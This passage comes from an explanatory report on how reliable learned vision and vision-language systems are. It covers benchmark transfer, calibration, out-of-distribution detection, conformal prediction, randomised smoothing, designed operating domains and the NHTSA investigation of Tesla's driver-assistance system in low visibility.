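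*Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) makes the broadest criticism, that no test set can represent open-ended use. An animal can appear at any distance and angle, against any background and among any other species. Even with only 10 distances, 10 angles, 50 backgrounds and 20 neighbouring species, there are 100,000 combinations, more than the number of pictures in most benchmarks. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*, O'Shea-Wheller says that a model trained on stock images of cats will do well on other stock images, but that this won't make it effective at detecting cats in the wild.

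The model with the best benchmark score is not always the best one to use. When researchers manually checked measurements of the posture of birds in flocks, the models with the best standard scores were not the most accurate. In tests on skin lesions and brain scans, a model's initial accuracy did not predict how well it withstood images altered to fool it.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray go further than their evidence when they conclude that most, if not all, measures of how well models transfer are severely misleading outside tightly constrained uses. Their main example, the fall from 97% to 36% reported by Tabak and colleagues, is the worst of four results at new sites. The best was 91%, in a Canadian province that had supplied no training pictures. The network was also small and dates from 2020. And a system doesn't need to have seen every combination of angle and background if it can recognise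 an animal's body whatever is behind it.

A benchmark can rank models correctly and still be a poor guide to how often the best one will be wrong at a particular site. ImageNet models kept their ranking on a new test set, but every score fell by more than ten percentage points. The ranking may be enough for someone choosing between two general-purpose models, but a park that wants to count its deer needs to know the error rate at its own site.

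O'Shea-Wheller and Murray therefore recommend testing a model on labelled pictures from the place where it will be used, with online preview tools that let users try it on their own data before adopting it. Even a small test can prevent the worst mistakes. With 100 randomly chosen pictures, the Missouri project would have had a margin of error of about 9 percentage points by the normal approximation, enough to show that its accuracy was far below 97%. The Canadian project would have needed a larger sample to tell 91% from 97%.

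A test like this goes out of date when the camera, the season or the species change. In the Exeter statement, Murray warns that a failing system may still seem very confident, so users can't count on it to flag the change. (Whether confidence scores can detect unfamiliar inputs is a separate question.)

### Which kinds of content fail first

When inputs differ from the training data, systems are probably better at detecting that something is present than at identifying exactly what it is. At new sites, the networks that Tabak and colleagues trained were 91% to 94% accurate at telling whether a picture contained an animal and 36% to 91% accurate at naming the species. This would be expected because a deer-sized shape against a hillside is enough to show that an animal is there, while the markings that separate two species may cover only a few pixels. A blur 10 pixels wide can erase spots 5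 pixels wide but barely changes an animal 300 pixels long.

The two networks' accuracies are hard to compare because the networks were tested on different pictures, and deciding between two answers is easier than choosing among 59. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many animals the network missed, since a network that always answered "empty" would score well wherever most pictures were empty.

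When a model gets the species wrong, it may get the broader category wrong too. In Paez Salamanca's test, for the typical mammal family, GPT-5.2 still named the right family in 31.2% of its species errors. For the typical fish family, it did so in only 1.8%, and 18.8% of its wrong answers weren't fish at all. Recording only the family name would therefore correct some of the mammal errors but very few of the fish errors.

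Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, studied the errors of two models small enough to run on cheap hardware: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed by storing each weight in four bits, and SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many weights. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorted 100 of each model's wrong answers to questions about everyday photographs. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

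| Type of error | SmolVLM2-500M | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to identify a prominent object | 19 | 15 |
| Right object, wrong colour, action or other attribute | 50 | 28 |
| Plausible answer that ignored the picture | 3 | 11 |
| Wrong position or count | 19 | 24 |
| Other | 9 | 22 |

Both models got attributes wrong more often than they overlooked objects. The compressed Qwen model also gave more answers that fit a typical scene instead of the actual one (prior substitution). These are shares of the errors, not error rates, so attributes may lead the table because many of the questions were about them. GPT-4o sorted the errors without seeing the pictures, using only the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, so it would often have struggled to tell an overlooked object from a guess.

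The errors in the table show how small models fail on undamaged photographs, but not what fails first when a picture gets worse. Erol tested blur separately on 100 pictures that both models had described or answered correctly, and each model got three of the blurred versions wrong. An uncompressed version of the Qwen model got none wrong, but a difference of three pictures could easily be chance. The study doesn't report which kinds of content those errors involved.

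The wording of a question can affect even whether a small model reports that an object is present. Erol showed the models pictures of an object and asked whether it was true that the object was *not* shown. On one set of photographs, SmolVLM2 wrongly agreed every time, and the compressed Qwen model did so 14% of the time. SmolVLM2 had already identified those objects correctly, so a plain question such as "Is there a dog?" would be safer on devices running a model of this size.

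Saxena and colleagues call current models "spatially fragile", by which they mean that changes to a picture's geometry reduce accuracy the most. Their averages combine all types of question, so they don't show that answers about position lose more accuracy than answers about colour or category. To find out which kinds of answer fail first, researchers would need to degrade a set of photographs in small steps and ask the same questions about presence, category, colour, count and text at every step. A user can run a small version of this test by taking pictures with their own camera as the light fades and seeing which answers change first.

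## Do confidence scores and formal guarantees show which reports to trust?

Confidence scores can help rank reports when the inputs resemble the training data, but a system can be very confident about things it never learned to recognise. Programs that try to flag unfamiliar inputs miss many of them. Conformal prediction and randomised smoothing give formal guarantees that are mathematically sound when their conditions hold. However, conformal prediction's guarantee holds on average over many inputs, and randomised smoothing guarantees only that a label is stable, so neither can certify that a particular report is true.

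### What a softmax probability measures

A classifier's confidence is usually its highest softmax probability. For each label,

probability = e^(score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying all three scores by five raises the first probability to 0.993 without changing the ranking or adding any information about the picture.

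Training encourages this growth. If the first label is right, the larger scores cut the loss from 0.41 to 0.007. A network that already labels nearly all its training pictures correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its weights, which makes it more confident without making it more accurate.

Developers often correct for this with *temperature scaling*, which divides all the scores by one number chosen on held-out pictures. Dividing by five would turn the 0.993 back into 0.67. This can make confidence match accuracy on average for pictures like the held-out ones, but it can't separate familiar pictures from strange ones because it uses the same number for every picture.

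### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network becomes almost certain of some label if its input moves far enough in almost any direction. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. The proof has three steps:

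1. As long as no unit switches between zero and passing, every score changes in a straight line as the input changes.
2. The network has a limited number of units, so it has a limited number of on/off patterns, and each pattern covers one region with flat sides. An input moving outward in a straight line can't re-enter a region it has left, so it eventually stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region, the gap between the top score and each of the others keeps growing, unless two labels have exactly the same slope. The top softmax probability therefore approaches one.

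If there are two labels and the gap between their scores grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is 99.3% after 10 units and 99.995% after 20, regardless of what the input has become.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. So they also multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident, then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. For four ordinary networks, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%.

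Their other tests used more realistic pictures. The table shows the average confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. In every row but the first, none of the ten labels is right. The last column is for a network that the team also trained to give all ten labels equal probability when shown noise, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible.

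| Pictures shown to the network | Ordinary training | Trained on noise as well |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures of the ten categories | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from 100 other categories | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% |

The extra training solved the problem for noise and greatly reduced it for house numbers, without making the network less accurate on its ten categories. It did not reduce the problem for ordinary photographs of things outside those categories, which a user is much more likely to submit.

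A design change can prevent arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable extra label will outscore the original ones as an input moves far away. The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar inputs that are close to the training data, such as an escaped canary shown to a system trained on garden birds.

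### Calibration depends on the mix of reports

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the reports it gives at 80% confidence are right. On new pictures of its ten categories, the ordinary network in the table was 91.1% accurate at an average confidence of 94.9%. A similar network with 100 categories was 68.0% accurate at an average confidence of 75.1%. Both were overconfident, but a user who knew about the gap could still have used the scores.

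In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato argues that softmax outputs lack the basic features of a measure of confidence and that ad hoc corrections give arbitrary results. This criticism seems right for unfamiliar inputs but too strong for familiar ones.

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting reports into groups with similar confidence:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of reports × |accuracy − average confidence|)

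If half of a model's reports have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time, the calibration error is 5 percentage points.

A low calibration error can hide large differences between kinds of content. Suppose a model gives 900 reports at 80% confidence, of which 600 are about text and 300 are counts. If 95% of the text reports and 50% of the counts are right, then 720 of the 900 are right, or 80%. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence is 15 points too low for text and 30 points too high for counts. Anyone who relies on counts therefore needs calibration measured on counts.

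Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but its scores are useless for deciding which reports to check.

### When vision-language models express doubt

Measuring confidence is harder when a model answers in words, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. If a model gives "four" a probability of 40%, "4" 35% and "five" 25%, its most likely wording has a probability of only 40%, even though the two wordings that mean four total 75%.

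*Semantic entropy* avoids this by asking the model several times, grouping answers that mean the same thing and calculating the entropy of the groups. Astra's three different ring counts would give an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. Its three identical wrong answers about where the fox was looking would give zero. Like any check that relies on repetition, the method can detect guesses but not errors that the model makes consistently.

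Few evaluations measure calibration separately for each kind of content. There is more evidence about *abstention*, declining to report because the input doesn't support an answer. Vo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which models rarely flagged artificially degraded medical images as poor, even when prompted to, and gave inaccurate diagnoses instead. They also cite Shin and colleagues, who found that models gave overconfident wrong answers about degraded charts.

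The evidence for other kinds of content is mixed. When Asadi and colleagues left out the picture, leading models of late 2025 usually described the missing picture without any sign of doubt. GPT-5.2 got fewer than one in ten species names right, and it appropriately marked few of them as confident. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained too much, often declining to answer questions about sounds that were clearly present.

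Whether abstention is worthwhile depends on how often it is needed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions come with a missing or wrong image. At the rates that Ahmed and colleagues measured, retraining a model to decline such images would cut its errors on them from 45 to 6, but the model would also decline 2,178 valid questions, some of which it might have declined without retraining. That might be acceptable in a hospital but would not be to most users of a phone app.

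The models' internal numbers may also provide warnings, since probes that Vo and colleagues trained on them could predict some failures before the model answered.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

*Out-of-distribution detection* tries to flag inputs from outside the training distribution so that a system can decline them. Most detectors calculate a familiarity score from an already trained classifier and reject inputs that score below a threshold. Some use the classifier's confidence as the score. Others measure the distance from the input's *features* (the numbers in the layer just before the label scores) to those of training pictures.

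Researchers often set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures, then report the share of outside pictures that are also accepted. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random familiar picture gets a higher familiarity score than a random outside one, which would be 50% with guessing.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a difficult test from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had rechecked ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and left 2,597 without any of the 1,000 labels. The team's annotators compared each of these with similar ImageNet categories, using a description by GPT-5.4 and a reverse image search. They agreed that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 categories, such as a Denison barb (a small freshwater fish) that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Another 962 showed an object from one of the categories, and the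 annotators could not settle the remaining 980.

The team then tested eight ImageNet classifiers, each with 21 detection methods. The best pairing still accepted 64.4% of the outside pictures. The team also tested vision-language models, and every combination of either kind accepted at least 51% of them.

These are unusually hard cases, because people had already mistaken each picture for a listed category. One strong classifier accepted outside pictures at 3.8 times the rate it did on NINCO, an earlier benchmark. But look-alikes are also the outside inputs most likely to fool users, who would immediately notice an obvious error such as an app labeling a kettle as a boot.

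Even so, most flags can be false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures are look-alikes from outside the list. At the usual threshold, the best ImageNet classifier would flag about 36 of them, along with 495 familiar pictures, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

Choosing a detector in advance is also hard. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared detection methods across 56 models and found that over 20% of the variation in results came from how particular models and methods interacted. Further gains in a model's ordinary accuracy sometimes made detection worse. A detector's published score is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with a different classifier.

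### What can be learned from familiar examples alone

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect outside inputs from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm's error gets arbitrarily close to the best possible error as the training set grows, for every combination of familiar and outside distributions under consideration.

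They proved that no algorithm can do this in general, and an example shows why. Suppose a training set contains only robins, and 10% of them are brown juveniles. Half the pictures from each of two gardens are of robins. In the first garden, the other half show a brown species that looks identical to a juvenile robin in photographs. In the second, the other half show kettles.

| Rule for brown birds | Error with look-alike birds | Error with kettles |
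|---|---|---|
| Accept them | 50% | 0% |
| Reject them | 5% | 5% |

The best rule depends on what the outside pictures show, but the training set is the same for both gardens, so more pictures of robins can't show which rule is best.

The example depends on familiar and outside pictures overlapping. Fang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, detection is impossible even when the two don't overlap. Their longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives conditions under which detection is possible. One practical case is when outside images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. For standard fully connected networks and distributions that don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.

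Digital pictures meet that last condition, but a proof that the error eventually vanishes doesn't show that any realistic training set is large enough. The number of possible 224 by 224 colour pictures has more than 360,000 digits.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reply that the theory need not be so pessimistic. They let the number of examples needed depend on the distribution, instead of requiring one limit for all distributions. Even then, detection is not always learnable when familiar and outside inputs don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But it becomes learnable if every outside input is at least some known distance from every familiar one. An algorithm can then accept inputs within that distance of a training example and reject the rest.

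A developer can't check how far away the outside inputs are without examples of them, and photographs of two moth species may differ less than two photographs of the same moth. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do reasonably well because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties. That is plausible, but a user can't assume that the next unfamiliar input will have them too.

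### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scoring rules won't solve the problem. A confidence-based detector measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose, and a feature-based one measures whether the features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

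A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, because its training had never required it to tell the two apart. A feature-based detector got an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

A classifier's confidence can be a misleading sign of whether a picture is familiar. Classifiers are unsure about ImageNet pictures that contain objects from several ImageNet categories, even though these pictures are familiar, and detectors could barely separate them from pictures outside the dataset (an AUROC of around 60%). Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet category, got about the same confidence as familiar pictures.

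To find out how much of the failure comes from the features, the team trained a simple classifier on both familiar and outside examples, though a real detector has no outside examples to train on. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a hard test. The team calls this error irreducible for any detector that uses those features. I would treat it as an estimate, because the classifier could only draw a straight boundary and a more flexible one might have done better. Existing detectors did worse than this classifier, so they were also failing to use information in the features.

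Several proposed fixes have costs or narrow benefits:

- Training a network to be unsure about a set of outside pictures improved detection on most tests, but it lowered accuracy on altered pictures of familiar things by more than 10 points.
- In a network that told keyboards from porcupines, an "anything else" label trained on cups and skyscrapers worked for bottles and cans. It failed for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.
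- Averaging over many plausible networks measures uncertainty about the weights. This shrinks as familiar data accumulates, even though the outside world still contains just as many unfamiliar things.

Modelling the training pictures directly doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and outside inputs are drawn from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs. But 2 is about 7 times as likely to be an outside input as a familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar. A detector that measures only how rare an input is among familiar ones has to treat the two alike.

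*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a reply to the 2025 argument, traces part of the problem to a benchmark whose "outside" pictures included a category that the classifier had been trained on. Correcting the benchmark raised an AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents this as complementary to the 2025 argument, and its own tests also found a gap between ordinary detectors and ones that had seen outside examples. The basic objection therefore stands, although benchmark errors explain some reported failures.

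Li, Lu and colleagues also question whether flagging unfamiliar images is always the right aim. A photo of a deer in fog is unlike the training pictures, but park staff would rather have the system recognise the deer than decline to answer.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong reports

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many errors, because systems also make mistakes on familiar ones. For example, Astra miscounts everyday things.

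Methods that are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs tend to be worse at detecting wrong answers, according to research cited in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026). This can be dangerous in driving. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that work on unfamiliar inputs for object detectors has focused on flagging new kinds of object, whereas the urgent failure is missing a pedestrian, one of the most familiar objects in the training data.

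*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) therefore argues for testing a system on familiar and outside inputs together and judging how well it avoids both kinds of error. This is closer to what users need, since they want to know whether a label is wrong, whatever the reason. The result depends on the mix of inputs, so the test needs roughly the same share of outside pictures as the system will receive in use.

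### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses. For a rate of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Collect *n* labelled pictures that played no part in training. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 pictures, this is the 90th.
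3. For a new picture, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is no larger than that number.

If the 90th number is 0.85, the set contains every label whose probability is at least 15%. A picture that the clothing classifier rates as 50% shirt, 28% coat and 16% pullover would get all three labels.

The guarantee requires the inputs to be *exchangeable*, meaning every order of the 99 calibration pictures and the new one is equally likely. The new picture's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however bad the classifier is, although a bad one produces large sets.

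The 90% is an average over both new pictures and possible calibration sets. With only 99 calibration pictures, the long-run rate for a particular set could easily be 85% or 95%. More calibration pictures narrow that range.

Like the margin on a held-out test score, the guarantee covers many inputs together. The rate could be 95% on nine-tenths of inputs and 45% on the rest:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

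If the remaining tenth were the pictures taken at night, the sets would be wrong more than half the time for someone who mostly needed night pictures.

The guarantee can also hold when definite answers are less than 90% reliable. Suppose half of the pictures get a set with all ten labels, which is always right but uninformative, and the other half get a single label, which is right 80% of the time. The average is 90%, so the guarantee holds.

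### Why the guarantee can't cover each input

Developers can make the 90% guarantee hold within each group, rather than only on average across all pictures, by calibrating the groups separately. For example, they can set one threshold for day and another for night, each based on its own labelled pictures. The same approach could give counts, species names and text their own thresholds. It works only for groups that the system can tell apart in advance, and each group needs enough labelled examples.

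The approach doesn't extend to single pictures. A new photograph will almost never appear among the calibration pictures, so those pictures would be the same whichever label was correct for it. To guarantee a 90% chance of including the photograph's correct label, whatever it is, a method would have to include each possible label at least 90% of the time. With ten labels, the set would contain at least nine on average, and with ImageNet's 1,000 labels it would contain at least 900. Smaller sets require an assumption about how similar pictures relate to one another, and the guarantee is then only as reliable as that assumption.

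The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which fails when the inputs change. If Tabak and colleagues had calibrated their wildlife classifier's prediction sets on pictures from its training sites, those sets would probably have contained the right species in Missouri far less than 90% of the time. Recalibrating with labelled pictures from Missouri would restore the guarantee there until conditions changed. Scorzato argues that every error estimate depends on assumptions that evidence can't fully justify. In conformal prediction, the main assumption is at least explicit.

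A missing label is harder to fix. A set drawn from garden-bird labels can't contain "canary", so each picture of a canary counts against the 90%. Vision-language models have a similar problem because they can't list every possible answer. If the true answer isn't among the candidates a model produces, no threshold can add it to the set.

### What randomised smoothing guarantees

*Randomised smoothing* protects a label against small changes to the picture. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, classifies all the copies and reports the most common label. If pA is the probability of that label under the noise, pB is the probability of the runner-up, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, no change smaller than R can alter the reported label:

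R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

The formula comes from a worst case. Changing the picture by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. At worst, this lowers the top label by d/σ standard deviations and raises the runner-up by the same amount. The two meet when

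Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ = Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ

and solving for d gives R.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.64. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of 0.64 spread evenly over all of them alters each one by 0.42 of a grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The table compares some other changes.

| Change to the picture | Size | Covered when R is 0.64? |
|---|---|---|
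| One colour value of one pixel changes by 160 levels | 0.63 | Yes |
| Every value changes by 1 level | 1.5 | No |
| A patch of 10 by 10 pixels changes by 100 levels | 6.8 | No |
| The whole picture gets 10 levels brighter | 15.2 | No |

The label may well stay the same after the last three changes, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. A sticker on a road sign, a passing cloud or a slight camera movement would also usually change the image too much for the guarantee to apply.

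More computing power increases the radius only a little. The system has to estimate pA from a limited number of noisy copies. Even if 100,000 copies all got the same label, it could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that pA is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9. A change of that size, spread evenly across the image, is still only about 1.2 grey levels per value.

More noise increases the radius but destroys detail. A σ of 0.5 is about 128 grey levels, enough to hide small print or the markings that separate two species. Halving the noise halves the radius if pA and pB stay the same.

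The guarantee holds even if the label is wrong. A program that labels every picture "deer" has a pA of 1 and an unlimited radius. If a real classifier labels a picture of a pronghorn "deer", a certificate with a radius of 0.64 guarantees that it will give the same wrong label to every picture within that distance of the original.

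## Why do these systems have no designed domain of reliable output?

A *designed domain* is the range of inputs and outputs over which a maker builds a device to be accurate to a stated tolerance. Barcode readers and thermometers have one, but learned vision and audio systems don't, because their behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from a written specification. Makers can prevent many errors by restricting the conditions in which people use such a system. But they describe those conditions in human terms, such as "daylight", which may not match the conditions in which the network is accurate.

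### Two devices that have one

The barcode on most groceries stands for 13 digits, and the last is a check digit that depends on the other twelve. For 4006381333931, the reader multiplies the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adds up the results:

4 + 0 + 0 + 18 + 3 + 24 + 1 + 9 + 3 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 89

The check digit must bring the total to a multiple of ten, so it is 1. According to GS1's *AIDC validation rules*, part of the international barcode standard, the reader checks this automatically.

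Misreading one digit changes the total by 1 to 9, or by three times that amount. Neither change is ever a multiple of ten, so the reader rejects every single-digit error. But swapping the neighbouring 3 and 8 in this number lowers the total by exactly ten, so the reader accepts the wrong number. It also accepts one in ten random strings of 13 digits.

The stripes provide a much stronger check. A barcode has 95 narrow strips, each black or white, which allows about 4 × 10²⁸ patterns. Only 10¹² are valid, so a random pattern would pass about once in 40 quadrillion tries, and a reader pointed at an object without a barcode, such as a kettle, will almost certainly output nothing.

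An engineer can also calculate how often a wrong number will get through. Suppose that each digit has an independent 0.1% chance of turning into some other digit at random. About 1.3% of scans will contain an error, but a wrong number passes only if two or more errors cancel out, which happens in about nine scans per million. (The check covers only the reading. If someone sticks a label for peas on a tin of peaches, the reader will correctly report the number for peas.)

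A digital fever thermometer might have a stated range of 35 to 42 °C and a tolerance of ±0.1 °C. The electrical resistance of its sensor changes with temperature along a known, smooth curve, so the maker can test it at a few temperatures and rely on the curve in between. Many thermometers show "Lo" or "Hi" when the temperature is outside the range. This check is easy to build because the range is defined by temperature, which the thermometer already measures.

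### Why training doesn't produce one

Engineers can build a barcode reader from the definition of a valid barcode, but there is no comparable definition of a bus, so learned vision systems have to rely on people's labels instead. As *Computer vision is badly defined* points out, a picture might show part of a bus, a drawing of one, or just a wheel of a kind that delivery trucks also use.

The essay's larger objection is that labels work only for questions with one right answer. Drivers constantly make judgments that people disagree about, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. A tolerance limits how far a report can be from the true value, so nobody can state one for a report with no agreed true value.

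Learned systems also have nothing like the thermometer's curve. Testing a network on two pictures doesn't show how it will behave on a third picture in between. Alcorn and colleagues, for example, found that rotating an object by 8 degrees could change a network's answer from right to wrong.

Even a perfect score on a held-out test leaves much of a network's behaviour unconstrained. Many different networks fit the training data and the test equally well, and nothing in the process determines which of them the developer gets. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

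The deer and the pronghorn make a small example. Suppose a network calculates

score = a × body + b × background

where "body" is +1 for a deer's shape and −1 for a pronghorn's, and "background" is +1 for forest and −1 for grassland. Training adjusts the weights a and b to give deer a score of +1 and pronghorn −1. If every deer in the training pictures stands in forest and every pronghorn in grassland, the two cues always have the same value. Any weights that add up to 1 are then perfect.

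The starting weights, which developers usually set at random, determine the outcome. Because the cues are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays the same.

| Starting weights (a, b) | Trained weights (a, b) | Score for a deer in forest | Score for a deer in grassland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, −0.4 | 0.9, 0.1 | +1 | +0.8 (deer) |
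| −0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.9 | +1 | −0.8 (pronghorn) |

No held-out test from the same places could tell these two networks apart.

Real networks can differ in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in random choices like the starting weights. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on the standard ImageNet test, but their accuracy varied much more on altered pictures, such as pixelated ones. Networks that graded eye disease from photographs of the retina also varied more in accuracy when the type of camera was missing from the training data.

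Underspecification matters less when the new pictures resemble the old ones. For example, the classifiers that Recht and colleagues retested kept almost the same ranking on new ImageNet pictures. A developer can also test for specific requirements, such as accuracy on each type of camera, and discard the networks that fail, but this covers only the requirements someone thought of.

Vision-language models are harder still to specify, because they accept any request. A barcode reader only reads barcodes, but a user can ask a vision-language model whether a tin is dented or how far away it is, and the model will usually answer. To give the model a designed domain, its maker would have to state a tolerance for every kind of content and show that each tolerance holds however the user words the question.

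Some learned systems could have a designed domain. A network that reads 5 by 5 grids of black and white cells has 33,554,432 possible inputs, so a developer who could define the right answer for each grid could test them all. The clothing classifier reads pictures of 28 by 28 grey pixels and has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible inputs, which is too many to test. The training distribution can't serve as the domain either, because nobody can write it down as a range, and programs built to detect inputs from outside it miss many of them.

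### Setting limits from outside

Car makers state the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as the type of road, the weather and the time of day. SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, calls these conditions the *operational design domain*. Despite the name, this need not be a domain of reliable output. J3016 only defines terms, so a maker can declare "motorways in daylight" without stating how many pedestrians the system will miss there.

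ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives makers a common way to describe these conditions. It divides them into scenery (such as junctions and road surfaces), the environment (such as rain, fog and light) and moving things (such as other traffic). This makes it easier to compare two systems' limits, or to check whether a test covered them.

Most safety engineering deals with faults, such as a broken wire, but a learned system can be dangerous without any fault. A car might brake hard on a motorway because its camera system mistook a person on a billboard for a pedestrian. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these hazards. It classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, and it requires developers to look for the hazardous ones they don't yet know about. This is a sensible response to the lack of a designed domain, but developers can't show that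 they have found every such situation.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI components in road vehicles, including the choice of training data and the argument that the finished component is safe. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 that comes closer to a designed domain. Under it, developers should define the operating conditions of the learned component itself, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and monitor whether inputs stay within them.

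Showing that a network is accurate throughout a declared domain takes a lot of data. If it makes no mistakes on *n* independent test pictures, its error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence, so 3,000 pictures without a mistake are enough to show a rate below about 0.1%. Five types of road, five kinds of weather, four levels of light and five densities of traffic make 500 combinations. Testing all 500 to that standard would take 1.5 million pictures in total, without a mistake on any of them, and each combination would still contain many different scenes.

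### Why "daylight, dry road" may be the wrong boundary

People classify conditions by how they affect human perception, but a network's accuracy can depend on other differences. For example, the open vision-language models that Saxena and colleagues tested lost much less accuracy from severe darkening than from a mild blur. For those models, a rule that allowed daytime pictures and excluded dark ones would exclude many pictures they handle well and allow some blurred ones that they don't.

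Glare and dust are a more serious example for drivers, because both occur in daylight on dry roads. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, performs in these conditions. FSD steers and brakes the car while the driver is supposed to watch the road. It relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired.

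The investigation began in October 2024, after reports of four crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, and estimated that 2,410,002 vehicles had the system. By March 2026, NHTSA was describing the suspected defect as a failure to detect the problem and warn the driver, which is a failure to recognise the limits of the conditions in which the system is reliable.

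NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detection program might have affected three of the nine. The investigators also found other crashes in similar conditions. In each, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

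These findings don't provide an error rate, because they don't include the number of miles that cars drove using the system in glare or fog. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA's July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle can't clear and that stop the system from "properly classifying objects or the pathway ahead". Rain that the wipers can clear may not count. Whether visibility counts as reduced therefore depends partly on whether the system works, so a driver can't tell by looking at the weather.

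In its reply to the letter, Tesla also has to provide much of what a designed domain would contain. It has to state how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, how accurately the system measures relative speed in each, and which conditions the system can't recognise.

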